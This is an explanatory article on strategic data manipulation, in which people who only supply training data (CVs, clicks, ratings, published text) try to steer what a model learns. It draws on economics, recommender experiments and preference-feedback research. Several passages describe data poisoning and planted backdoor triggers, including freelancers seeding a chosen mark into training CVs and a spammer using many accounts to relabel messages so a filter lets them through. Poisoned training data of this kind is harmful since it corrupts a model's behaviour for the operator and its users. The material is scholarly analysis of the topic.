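# Strategic data manipulation: how people who can only supply data shape what a model learns

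## How models come to depend on data that other people supply

Strategic data manipulation means changing what one supplies for training a machine-learning model in order to influence the trained model. A social network user does this by scrolling past an interesting post so that the network won't show them many more like it. A paid rater does it by giving a search result a lower mark than it deserves to help a rival result. Both are *contributors*, meaning people whose data, labels or feedback enter training and who have no other access to the model. The *operator* is the firm, laboratory or agency that trains and deploys the model, and the *learner* is the training procedure that turns data into a model.

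Research on strategic data manipulation draws on economics, which has long studied people who misstate their preferences to get a better outcome. It also draws on computer security, where researchers use *data poisoning* to mean inserting or altering training data to change how a model behaves.

### How a learner fits a model to examples

A model, in the simplest case, is a rule that takes an input and returns an output. Nobody writes the rule by hand. The learner selects it from a large family of candidate rules, using examples. Each example pairs *features*, which describe a case, with a *label*, the answer that goes with the case. To compare candidates the learner needs a measure of error, the *loss*: a penalty $\ell(f(x), y)$ for predicting $f(x)$ when the label is $y$. Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010), in *Incentive compatible regression learning*, give the two usual choices for numerical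 labels, the squared difference $(f(x)-y)^2$ and the absolute difference $|f(x)-y|$. With $n$ examples, the learner looks for the rule $f$ that makes the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

as small as it can.

The operator wants a small loss on future cases, and that average over old cases is a good guide to it only if the new ones come from the same source. Operators therefore keep some examples out of the fitting (the *test data*, as against the *training data*) and measure the finished model on them. Test data show when a model has merely memorised its training examples. They are much less useful against a distortion that runs through both training and test data, since a model that reproduces the distortion will then score well.

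A model trained to minimise its average loss copies regularities in its training data. Suppose that 100 CVs in the data contain a certain phrase and that 80 of them carry the label "web developer". A rule that attaches the label wherever the phrase occurs makes 20 mistakes on these CVs, compared with 80 for a rule that never attaches it. Unless something else in the CVs separates the two groups better, the model will learn to attach the label when it finds the phrase. The loss is the same whether the phrase is evidence of skill or just happens to occur alongside it.

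Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, trained a system of this sort on 29,783 CVs of freelancers from an online labour platform. The features are the text of the CV, and the label is a set of up to ten skills in software and IT. They used 25,000 CVs for training and 4,783 for testing. They did not start from nothing: they took a language model that had already gone through training on general text and trained it further on the CVs, a step that engineers call *fine-tuning*. After five passes through the data the model got about 97 per cent of the single yes-or-no decisions about skills right. (That figure flatters it a little, because most CVs lack most of the ten skills. Of the skills it should have found, it found 88.9 per cent.)

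When a platform uses such a system, the operator wants tags that match what people can do, so that clients find the right person, while freelancers want tags that bring in work. These aims usually agree, since a database administrator is glad to have the tag "database administrator", but they conflict when a tag would earn a freelancer more than their actual skills would. Freelancers control the wording of their CVs and perhaps also the labels, which are the skills listed beside each CV in the training data, though Hardt and colleagues treat labels as much harder to change. One CV in 25,000 makes up only 0.004 per cent of the average that the learner minimises, so a single odd example will normally have no noticeable effect. Hardt and colleagues used the system to find out how many freelancers would have to act together to have one.

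When an operator fits part of a model to one person, as a video service does to learn what a given viewer likes, that person supplies nearly all the relevant data.

### Four channels from contributors to models

People supply training data through records they own, behaviour that others log, judgements they give when asked, and text they publish. A large language model may draw on most of these at once. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, data from partner organisations, people's conversations with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and work that experienced professionals produced for training, along with synthetic data from the company's earlier models.

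The owner of a CV or of a photograph on a picture-sharing site decides what goes into it and usually whether to take it down, but not which models it will train. In August 2020 Unsplash, a stock-photo site with about 360,000 contributors, released a dataset describing 25,000 of its pictures and allowed commercial use, including AI training. According to *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024), a database query selected the pictures from those that editors had featured and software had tagged "nature". A photographer who disliked this could delete pictures or close the account, but deletion does little to a model that has already been trained. In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) point out that how well deletion works depends on whether the law can make firms retrain or delete their models. They cite one American precedent, from 2021,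 in which the Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

Logged behaviour covers clicks, likes, viewing time, purchases, chats with an assistant and recordings of people at work. Contributors control their behaviour, but changing it to influence the model can mean giving up something they wanted, because the click that trains the model also opens the page. They have little say over what the operator records or infers. Some services let users opt out of training, as OpenAI does for individual users of ChatGPT and Codex. Until September 2025, Anthropic used Claude.ai chats for training only if the user had agreed. It then began to use them unless the user turned the setting off, as Open Terms Archive records in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Employees often have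 less choice. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, cite an OECD survey in which 75 per cent of American firms reported collecting data on their workers through surveillance tools, and 90 per cent of those firms said that workers could not opt out.

When an operator asks for a judgement, the contributor controls the answer completely but almost nothing else, because the operator chooses the question, who answers it and how to combine the answers. Dekel and colleagues give the example of search companies that hire people to score how well a web page fits a query. For the query "Jaguar", most search engines put the car maker first. A rater who prefers animals may score the car maker's site far too low, and a car enthusiast who expects this may score it far too high. They also describe the clothing chain Zara, which predicts each shop's weekly demand partly from its manager's requests.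 Managers' pay depends largely on their own shop's sales, and researchers who worked on the system believed that managers often asked for more than they needed when a popular article was running short. Language models depend on similar judgements through *preference feedback*, in which people judge which of a model's answers is better. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes the usual practice as plain averaging, with no allowance for raters who misreport. Unlike a user who clicks falsely and may miss a good video, a rater loses nothing by lying unless the operator can check the rating. Operators often can't, because they ask for ratings when they have no other way to know the answer.

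Published text is the largest channel by volume and the one in which contributors know least. In its first stage of training, a language model needs no separate labels. The features are a stretch of text and the label is whatever comes next, so anyone who writes in public supplies both. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra's training data includes more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. Some of it comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and some from GPTBot, the company's own collecting program. Writers control what they write and whether to publish it, but only the website's operator can post a machine-readable notice against collection, which OpenAI says it designed GPTBot to obey.

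Other refusals are respected less. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that data owners signal their wishes in several ways that the process of collecting web data does not fully respect. They estimate that 9 to 13 per cent of the samples in CommonPool, a dataset of images and text from the web, carry watermarks. Writers also cannot easily learn whether a model has used their work. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common form for providers of general-purpose models to describe their data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that no provider had named the specific websites it collected from, although the Commission asks for them in the form. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists kinds of site, such as patent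 repositories and community sites, but does not name any.

### The assumption that data do not react to the learner

Operators mostly treat all this material as if it would have been the same however they used it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) calls this the assumption that data are *exogenous*. Under this assumption, a person's response to a recommendation depends on the person and the recommendation, but not on the algorithm that produced it. If $q(B \mid Z)$ is the probability that a user shows behaviour $B$ when the platform recommends $Z$, exogeneity means that $q$ does not change when the platform switches algorithms.

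It is convenient to assume that people don't alter the data they supply to influence what a model learns. If so, a skipped video means that the viewer didn't care for it, and the platform can act on that. The platform can also use data gathered under last year's algorithm to train or compare candidates for next year's. Learning theory relies on the same idea when it treats examples as independent draws from one fixed distribution, which justifies expecting a model with a small loss on old cases to have a small loss on new ones. Dekel and colleagues argue that no guarantee of this kind is available unless contributors have reason to tell the truth, because otherwise they might all misreport together and leave the learner with an ill-defined problem. The assumption is also roughly true of a good deal of material, such as web pages written in 2005 by people who were not thinking about language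 models.

People who know that their data will train a model may change their behavior to influence what it learns. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. Across the experiments, these participants changed their play to teach the AI to propose fair splits, whether or not they stood to benefit from it themselves. When they played again, they continued to play this way even though they knew their choices would no longer train an AI.

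The researchers present this as a problem for systems meant to learn unbiased human preferences, but whether it is a problem depends on the operator's goal. The data misrepresent how people bargain when no AI is learning from them, but they may well be better than unaltered data for training an AI whose offers people will find fair.

How often this happens outside the laboratory depends on how many people realize they are training something, and a follow-up study suggests that few do. In Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), *Opting In?*, most participants agreed to AI training and most chose not to read what it involved. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers, while those who agreed without reading it played like people who had been told nothing about AI. So a consent notice may leave the operator with data from two groups that behave differently, and the operator may not be able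 to tell from the choices alone which group a person belongs to.

People can also respond by supplying less data. Cullen and colleagues showed 1,039 American employees a short video about what AI can do at work, and a random part of them also heard that records of employees' work can train such systems. Among respondents who had work-relevant knowledge in private messages or in their own AI chat histories, those who heard the addition were about 6 per cent less willing to share any of it with their employer. The effect is modest and concerns stated intentions. Peukert and colleagues observed actual behaviour in the Unsplash study, comparing photographers who had pictures in the released dataset with photographers who had none. Those with pictures in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40 per cent. They did not post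 less on Instagram, so it is hard to attribute the drop to a general loss of interest in photography. Luck also played a large part in which eligible pictures were included, because the database query did not sort them.

An operator that notices such reactions may look for a signal that people do not yet manage. Cen and colleagues describe a case in which users learn to be careful with the "like" button, so the platform starts to measure how long they pause over each post. Once users find out, they become careful about pausing too. The data also become less useful for other purposes, because behaviour that people adapted to one algorithm is a poor guide to how they would behave under another.

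### A short history

The first work on contributors' incentives came from economics and theoretical computer science. Perote and Perote-Peña studied how to fit a straight line to points when each point comes from a self-interested party. Dekel and colleagues then studied incentives in a general learning framework, in a 2008 conference paper and a full version published in 2010. About a decade later, researchers who study how people use and refuse to use technology became interested in the power of contributors as a group. In 2019, Nicholas Vincent and colleagues examined *data strikes*, in which people withhold or delete data to make a model worse. In 2021, Vincent and colleagues described these strikes as a form of *data leverage*, the influence the public has over technology companies because it supplies the data their products depend on. In 2023, Hardt and colleagues developed a mathematical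 theory of the idea, which they called *algorithmic collective action*.

Language models revived the older question about incentives. By 2024 preference feedback had become a standard part of their training, and most research on it assumed that raters were honest. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) dropped that assumption for groups that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. In December 2024, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* considered raters who give feedback over repeated rounds. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) looked for training methods under which no single rater can gain by misreporting.

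## What counts as strategic data manipulation

Researchers have several names for what contributors do to models, including misreporting, strategization, data leverage and algorithmic collective action. Each name belongs to one kind of contributor or one tactic. *Strategic data manipulation* covers all of them, on three conditions:

1. The contributor influences the model only through data for its training.
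2. The contributor decides what to supply, or what to hold back, because of the effect on the trained model.
3. The contributor wants the model to do something other than what the operator is training it to do.

No lie is necessary, and an attempt that fails still counts.

### What each condition rules out

The term covers only people who can influence a model solely by supplying data. It excludes an engineer who edits the code or an intruder who overwrites the weights, since they can install the model they want. Contributors have to find data that will lead the learner to that model, which can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues work out the difference for a learner that improves its model in small steps, each an average of adjustments computed from individual examples. In some distributed systems, participants send in adjustments directly, so a group could send ones that cancel everyone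 else's and push the model towards its own target. A group that can only supply examples has to find ones that produce those adjustments, which gets harder the smaller the group is and the more strongly the rest of the data push the model the other way.

Without the condition on purpose, any change in the data would count, including the random clicks of a rater who wants to go home. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, express purpose in terms of payoffs. Let $U(Z,B)$ be what a user gets from responding to recommendation $Z$ with behaviour $B$. A *naive* user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff. A *strategic* user picks the way of behaving, $\pi$, with the highest expected total over $T$ rounds,

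$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t,B_t)\right],$$

knowing that today's behaviour affects later recommendations. With only one round, the two users behave alike. The calculation uses the algorithm that the user believes in, which may not be the real one. Someone with a wrong idea of how the platform learns is still strategic, though perhaps not very good at it.

The condition on aims excludes people who are doing what the operator asked. The professionals who produce training material for OpenAI choose it for its effect on the model, but that is what OpenAI wants. *Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (Aryal, Termehchy and colleagues, 2026) defines the condition exactly. Given the same true data, the operator's payoff and the contributor's payoff must be highest for different models. In the paper's example, a model scores loan applicants by adding income and credit rating,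 each multiplied by a weight. The weights that best fit the true data are 1/3 each. A contributor who wants more generous scores would prefer 13/30 each, which raises the score of an applicant with the top income and credit rating from 0.67 to 0.87.

A difference in aims does not necessarily hurt the operator. In an earlier, theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues proved that a strategic user can raise the platform's payoff if the two sides' interests are close enough and the platform keeps its algorithm. Problems arise when the platform changes its algorithm. For example, a platform normally does better when it can choose among a wider range of models of its users, but this can lower its payoff when users are strategic.

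### Gaming, feedback, sabotage and disagreement

In *strategic classification*, people change their own features to get a better decision from an existing rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which gives $+1$ for acceptance and $-1$ for rejection. The Contestant sees $f$ and may then change features $x$ to $x'$ at a cost $c(x,x')$, for a payoff of $f(x')-c(x,x')$. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises $f$ by 2, so the Contestant does it if $c(x,x') < 2$. The Jury wants decisions that are right for the original features.

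Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with more books do better at school, but if a school selects pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose each book costs 0.05. A family will then buy up to 39 books to reach the bar, so a school that wants the families who started with more than 100 can set the bar at 140. (Families with 101 to 139 books now have to buy more just to get the place the school meant them to have.)

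The school set its rule before the parents bought books, so their purchases don't change it. Strategic data manipulation happens earlier, while the learner is still choosing a rule, and the contributor has to predict how the learner will respond. Hardt and colleagues call their theory of collective action a "conceptual reversal" of strategic classification, because individuals now anticipate the firm instead of the other way round. Retraining makes the two harder to separate, since an input the model classifies today may later be used to train it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) shows that which side leads depends on how often each side updates. An operator that retrains much faster than people adapt ends up responding to them.

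People can respond to an existing rule without trying to trick it. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, distinguishes gaming from genuine improvement, such as a job applicant learning the skill the model selects for. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (2022) describes settings in which people's responses help both them and the system.

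*Performative prediction* is the general case in which deploying a model changes the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when the operator deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The loss that the operator will actually suffer is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

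Here $\theta$ appears twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the cases to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, and the larger payments make default more likely, even though the borrower is not acting strategically.

An operator that keeps retraining may settle on a model that is best for the data it brings about, which Perdomo and colleagues call *performatively stable*. Another model may still have a lower loss on the data that it would bring about itself. In their simplest example, the model has one parameter, whose best value is $\mu$ if predictions have no influence. If predictions pull outcomes towards themselves with strength $\varepsilon$, retraining settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the lowest loss is at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. For $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, these values are about 0.22 and 0.25. The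 operator does better with the more extreme predictions because they make outcomes more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call this *steering*, as opposed to learning.

Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, and so does *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026). Strategic data manipulation fits that framework less well, because the data distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends only on the deployed model, while contributors may act before there is any model to deploy. In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, for example, people playing the ultimatum game changed their play merely because they had heard that an AI would learn from it.

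Sabotage is harder to distinguish from strategic manipulation. A saboteur who feeds a model bad data in order to ruin it seems to meet all three conditions. But the saboteur gains from every loss to the operator, and the condition on aims is best read as requiring aims that only partly conflict. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues raise a similar objection to early research on adversarial learning, which used games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. They argue that such games are a poor model of college admissions because both sides gain when a good college admits a good student. Freelancers who want a better tag also have something to lose if the platform's model becomes useless and clients leave. Data strikes count as strategic manipulation because the strikers use damage as a means to win a concession and would presumably stop if they got it.

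Honest disagreement changes a model without any strategy. Two raters may mark the same answer differently because they value different things, so what the model learns depends on which kind of rater the operator hires more of. According to *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025), researchers who use crowdsourced labels typically assume that most labellers get each item right. That assumption is reasonable when an item has a right answer, but otherwise it leads them to count a minority's sincere view as error. An operator that deletes unusual ratings to stop manipulation will also delete sincere ones.

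### Strategic noise

Learning theory has long had two standard models of bad data. In the first, errors are random, and each label flips with the same probability, below one half. If that probability is 20 per cent, the majority of five independent labels is wrong only about 6 per cent of the time, and more labels reduce the error further. In the second, an adversary replaces some of the examples with whatever does the most harm. Collecting more data does not fix this, and guarantees require that the adversary control only a small share of the data.

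Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, describe *strategic noise* as the middle ground. People introduce errors on purpose, but for their own benefit and not to wreck the result. This takes away what makes random errors manageable, because people with the same interest err in the same direction. If every shop manager asks for too much stock, more requests will not reveal the true demand. There may be no honest majority either. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) makes that point about strategic classification, where nothing ensures that a large share of the examples is clean. (It also shows that one style of algorithm for the adversarial case can be adapted, so the older theory is not useless here.)

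Treating contributors as self-interested gives the operator some knowledge of why they lie. A self-interested contributor will send bad data only if they benefit, whereas an adversary will send it to any learner. If the learner is strategyproof, meaning that no single contributor can gain by misreporting whatever the others do, the operator can hope for honest data even when every contributor is selfish. Chen and colleagues therefore find the adversarial view often too pessimistic.

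The guarantee depends, though, on the operator being right about what people want. Chen and colleagues assume that each person cares only about the prediction for their own case and wants it to be close to the true value. That assumption doesn't hold for a rater who takes money from a rival website.

A user's report may convey some information even when the operator can't remove the motive to mislead. Aryal and colleagues consider a model that is a single number between 0 and 1. The user knows which number their true data support but wants the operator to adopt one that is higher by $b$. The operator considers every number in the range equally likely and can't check the user's report. They prove that a report can influence the operator only if $b$ is below 1/4. With $b=0.1$, for instance, the user can credibly report whether the number is below or above 0.3, and the operator responds with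 0.15 or 0.65. A user whose number is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so has no reason to prefer either report. If $b$ is 1/4 or more, every user would claim a high number, and the operator would do best to ignore all the reports.

### Hard cases

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues give the example of a Spotify listener who skips a song they like, a "guilty pleasure", so that the service won't play too many similar ones. The skip counts as strategic because the listener means it to influence later recommendations. The same skip would be ordinary data if the listener were getting off a bus, or were trying to give up sentimental ballads with no thought of the algorithm. The listener's and the service's aims differ only slightly, since both want good recommendations. But a service that learns to predict what people will play is learning something this listener doesn't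 want it to act on.

Fans who add the same song to their playlists so that a music service will recommend it to strangers are engaging in strategic data manipulation, even though nothing in the playlists is false. Adding the song just because they like it would not count. The fans have no control over the strangers' playlists, but *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that collective action can work without such control.

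Because of its timing, adding a keyword to a CV after the model is fixed counts as strategic classification rather than strategic data manipulation. Freelancers who *plant a signal*, teaching a model to link a chosen mark to a chosen output, have to act both before and after training. They put the mark into CVs that the platform will train on, and later into the CVs that they want to receive that output. Only the first step changes the model. If the platform later retrains on the lone worker's CV, the keyword becomes training data, but this is a side effect unless the worker intended it. Coordination doesn't distinguish the two practices, because people can also coordinate after training. In *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), a small group of users alter their inputs together to correct a deployed model's errors without retraining.

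Suppose an annotator thinks an answer deserves 4 out of 10 but rates it 1. This misreporting counts as strategic data manipulation if the annotator wants to lower the average rating from which the model will learn. Another annotator may sincerely think the answer deserves 1, and a third may be entering 1s to finish early. The operator receives the same rating from all three, and whether it counts as manipulation depends on the annotator's beliefs and intent, which only the annotator knows.

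Deleting an account in protest counts as strategic data manipulation if the person does it to make the model worse. That person has joined a data strike, and withholding data is one way of choosing what to supply. Leaving over a rise in fees doesn't count, because the loss of training data is incidental.

A spammer with a thousand accounts might reword messages to get past the current filter, which is strategic classification. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. They assumed that changing a message costs the spammer revenue, since a message that exists to spread a harmful link is not much use without the link. If the spammer instead uses the accounts to mark the messages as legitimate, so that the next filter learns to let them through, this is strategic data manipulation. The number of accounts matters because a strategyproof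 learner removes the gain from misreporting for one contributor at a time, so its guarantee does not cover one person acting as a thousand contributors.

### The dispute over the word "attack"

Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial". The manipulation arises because individuals and the firm have different objectives, and Hardt and colleagues consider it legitimate for individuals to pursue their own interests. In technical terms, they say, the closest research is on data poisoning. Security researchers would recognise a planted signal as a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes a model give an output someone else has chosen.

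*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a standard vocabulary for that field. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A goal here is the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate, such as its availability or integrity. Whether the attacker has a good reason doesn't affect the classification. The best argument for this usage is that the operator usually can't see the reason. If underpaid freelancers and sellers of fake credentials submit similar data, a defence will stop both groups or neither. *Sync or Sink* (2025), whose stated aim is to promote socially valuable collective action, acknowledges that there could be malicious uses.

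The best argument against the word "manipulation" is that using it prejudges who is in the right. The word suggests that the operator has a claim to the *base distribution*, the data it would have received had nobody acted strategically, and that contributors do wrong by departing from it. Few people would say that a worker does wrong by writing a CV with a human recruiter in mind.

The word may also narrow what researchers think to study. *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined 88 broader-impact statements from papers on attacks and defences at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference that required such statements. Of these, 62 treated resistance to attack as good whatever the system was for. In 38, the researchers described attackers as bad and defenders as good, and only 8 statements rejected that assumption. This is modest evidence about what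 researchers value, because 58 of the statements mostly repeated their own papers' conclusions, and the people who classified them were critics of the field.

Other writers use the same word without implying blame. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) urges security researchers to talk to people who attack systems for socially beneficial reasons. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) treats the adversary as an ally and proposes a field of research on attacks with legitimate human-rights or humanitarian motives. This usage requires someone to judge the motives, whereas the security usage does not. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) uses the plainer word "editing" for the changes that members of a collective agree to make to their data before the platform receives it.

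The word "attack" does little harm when the question is how much bad data a learner can withstand. But it is misleading for an operator that discovers its own users have coordinated to edit their data, because it makes removing that data look like the only response. The operator could also ask the users what they want and change the model.

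## Single users who shape their own recommendations

A freelancer who changes one CV out of 25,000 has almost no effect on a model that tags everyone's CVs. A single person has much more influence over a recommender, because part of it learns that person's tastes from their own clicks, likes and viewing time. People engage in *user strategization* when they change this behavior to influence their own future recommendations. They can do this alone, and they bear the consequences themselves.

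### The price of a false signal

Strategic users usually give up some immediate payoff, which a naive user would never do, to get a higher total over all rounds. Cen and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but fears that watching it will lead the platform to recommend only cat videos.

Skipping the video makes sense only if there are enough later rounds to make up for the lost enjoyment. As an invented example, suppose that watching a cat video is worth 2 and skipping it is worth nothing. The user believes that one view will fill every later round with cat videos, while a skip will bring a mixture worth 3 per round. Over $T$ rounds, watching yields $2T$ and skipping yields $3(T-1)$. With two rounds, the user should watch, because watching yields 4 and skipping yields 3. The choices tie at three rounds, and over ten rounds skipping is better, yielding 27 compared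 with 20.

The best choice also depends on what the user thinks the platform records. Someone who believes that only likes count can watch the video without liking it and expect the mixture afterwards, for a total of 29 over ten rounds. If the platform actually uses viewing time, that person will get ten rounds of cats and a total of 20. So two people with identical tastes may leave different data because they have different beliefs about the algorithm.

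### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues predicted from this that strategic users would change their behaviour when given new information about how the algorithm learns, or when told that recommendations will follow. Naive users would not change their behaviour in either case.

On a real platform, recommendations change along with users' behaviour, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. So the researchers built their own music player that chose songs at random. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. Each participant had two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

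At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the study was testing an algorithm that would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. They told the other half that the aim was to learn what people in general like. In the first session, they asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they told some participants, chosen at random, that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to the time they spent on each song, and gave the rest no new information.

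Participants who were told that likes and dislikes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. (The paper's abstract puts the ratio at 1.9, though these averages give about 1.8.) Compared with participants who were told nothing new, the first group rated 2.9 more songs and the second rated 3.0 fewer. The descriptions had no clear effect on average listening time. People who want to signal through listening time might instead stay longer with favourites and leave other songs sooner. There was a hint of this, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

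Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls than those who did not. They also spent less time on each song, perhaps giving up some listening to supply more feedback. The increase in the number of songs rated was 4.7 among frequent users of music services, who presumably have more to gain from good recommendations, and 1.5 among infrequent users.

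One result fits the theory less well. If people respond to a description of the algorithm to get better recommendations, the description should matter most to those who expect to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. They suggest that people bring habits and beliefs from real services, so even participants who would receive no recommendations may have acted as if they would. That is plausible, but participants may also have been trying to help the researchers learn what people like.

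A more general worry is that participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted, which psychologists call a *demand effect*. Cen and colleagues give three reasons why this can't be the main explanation. First, each participant saw only one version of the study's purpose, which mentioned no particular behaviour, yet those who expected recommendations changed on every measure. Second, people who had heard only about listening time also used likes less, though their instructions did not mention likes. Third, responses differed by age. The promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, compared with 1.3 more for older participants.

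The first two reasons are good evidence that people weren't simply following hints. They are weaker evidence against a general wish to be helpful, since someone told that an algorithm is trying to learn their tastes may click more out of politeness. The age difference adds little evidence, because younger and older people could also differ in how they try to please.

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. They had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions. On average, it classified 47 per cent of participants as clearly strategizing on real platforms, 28 per cent as not strategizing, and 25 per cent as unclear. These figures are rough, because the 47 per cent figure has a standard deviation of 19 percentage points and the question gave examples of strategizing that people could agree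 with.

The answers are more useful for showing what people do. Some participants clicked "like" on songs they disliked to hear similar bands. Others used private windows to browse without affecting their later recommendations, and one kept many YouTube accounts so that opening a friend's links would not affect theirs. Another left videos playing in an empty room to make their preferences harder for the algorithm to predict.

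The experiment shows that beliefs about an algorithm can change behaviour, even when the algorithm stays the same. It can't show how often this happens on real services, which rarely tell users what they record. It also doesn't show how many participants strategized, because it compares group averages and each participant saw only one description. Whether people get better recommendations this way is unknown. Music is a low-stakes case, and people may behave differently when an algorithm chooses their news or work.

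### When strategization helps the operator

In an earlier theoretical paper, Cen and colleagues study how a user's strategizing affects a platform's operator. They model repeated interactions between the two. The operator first declares its algorithm, the rule that turns its beliefs about the user into recommendations. It also declares a finite list of user models $\hat q_1, \hat q_2, \dots$, each giving the probability of every possible response to every recommendation. The user knows both the algorithm and the list, and then picks a strategy.

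When the user responds to recommendation $Z_t$ with behaviour $B_t$, the operator updates the weight $\mu_t$ that it gives each model by Bayes' rule:

$$\mu_{t+1}(\hat q_i)=\frac{\mu_t(\hat q_i)\,\hat q_i(B_t\mid Z_t)}{\sum_j \mu_t(\hat q_j)\,\hat q_j(B_t\mid Z_t)}.$$

A model gains weight when it gave the user's actual response a higher probability than the other models did. In simple cases, nearly all the weight ends up on the model that predicts the user best, even if none of the models is right. A strategic user chooses responses with that end point in mind, so an operator can't remove the incentive by waiting a while before using new data.

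In one example, a film service earns 1 from every click. The user gains 1 by clicking on a film they like and loses 1 by clicking on one they dislike. The service has three models, for people who click only on horror, only on comedy, or on both. It mostly recommends films in proportion to their estimated chance of being clicked, and occasionally picks one at random.

Suppose there are ten horror films and ten comedies, and each model predicts clicks on 99 per cent of the films in its genre or genres. The user likes five of the horror films and one comedy. If they naively click on all six, the click on the comedy rules out the horror-only model, which assigned that click a probability of zero. The service settles on the model for people who like both genres and recommends all 20 films equally. Since the user likes 6 of the 20, the user and the service each get an average payoff of 0.30 per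 recommendation.

A strategic user ignores the comedy, so the service settles on the horror-only model and recommends horror. The user likes half of these recommendations, and both sides get a payoff of about 0.50. Cen and colleagues prove that in this setting a user's strategic behavior never lowers the operator's payoff as long as the algorithm and the list of models stay fixed. They prove the same for any setting in which the user and the operator have identical payoffs.

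### When the operator changes something

The service could add a fourth model, for people who click on half the films they see, whatever the genre. This would fit the strategic user better than the horror-only model, because the user ignores half the horror films they see. The horror-only model gives each of these refusals a probability of 1 per cent, and the new model would give it 50 per cent. The service would therefore settle on the new model and go back to recommending all 20 films.

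The user had benefited from being misclassified as a horror fan. With the better-fitting model, they would have to click on nine of the ten horror films, including four they dislike, to be classified that way again. That would give them a payoff of only 0.10 per recommendation, compared with 0.30 for clicking naively. The user therefore clicks naively, and the operator's payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.30.

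If the fourth model had instead matched the user's real taste, the service would have recommended the six films they like, and they would have had no reason to hide the comedy. But an operator can't easily know in advance which kind of model it is adding.

Strategization also misleads an operator that uses old data to predict how a new algorithm would perform. Suppose a second user likes eight of the horror films and five of the comedies. This user also hides the comedies, because they would like 80 per cent of a horror feed but only 65 per cent of a mixed one. The service now considers recommending toxic films much less often. The films it marks as toxic happen to be the eight horror films this user likes and the five comedies they dislike.

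The service has no record of this person clicking on a comedy, so it expects slightly fewer clicks from the new algorithm, whose occasional random picks would include less horror. But the user would switch to clicking only on comedies, and they would like nearly every comedy left in the feed. They would click on almost 100 per cent of recommendations, up from 80 per cent. An operator that relied on its data would therefore reject a change that would benefit both it and the user.

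Cen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Even if the operator's models can represent almost any behaviour, the prediction is badly wrong for some user and some algorithm almost identical to the current one. If the operator's payoff is about equally variable whatever the user does, the error can be nearly as large as the whole range of possible payoffs. With naive users, the operator can make the error as small as it likes by using detailed enough models.

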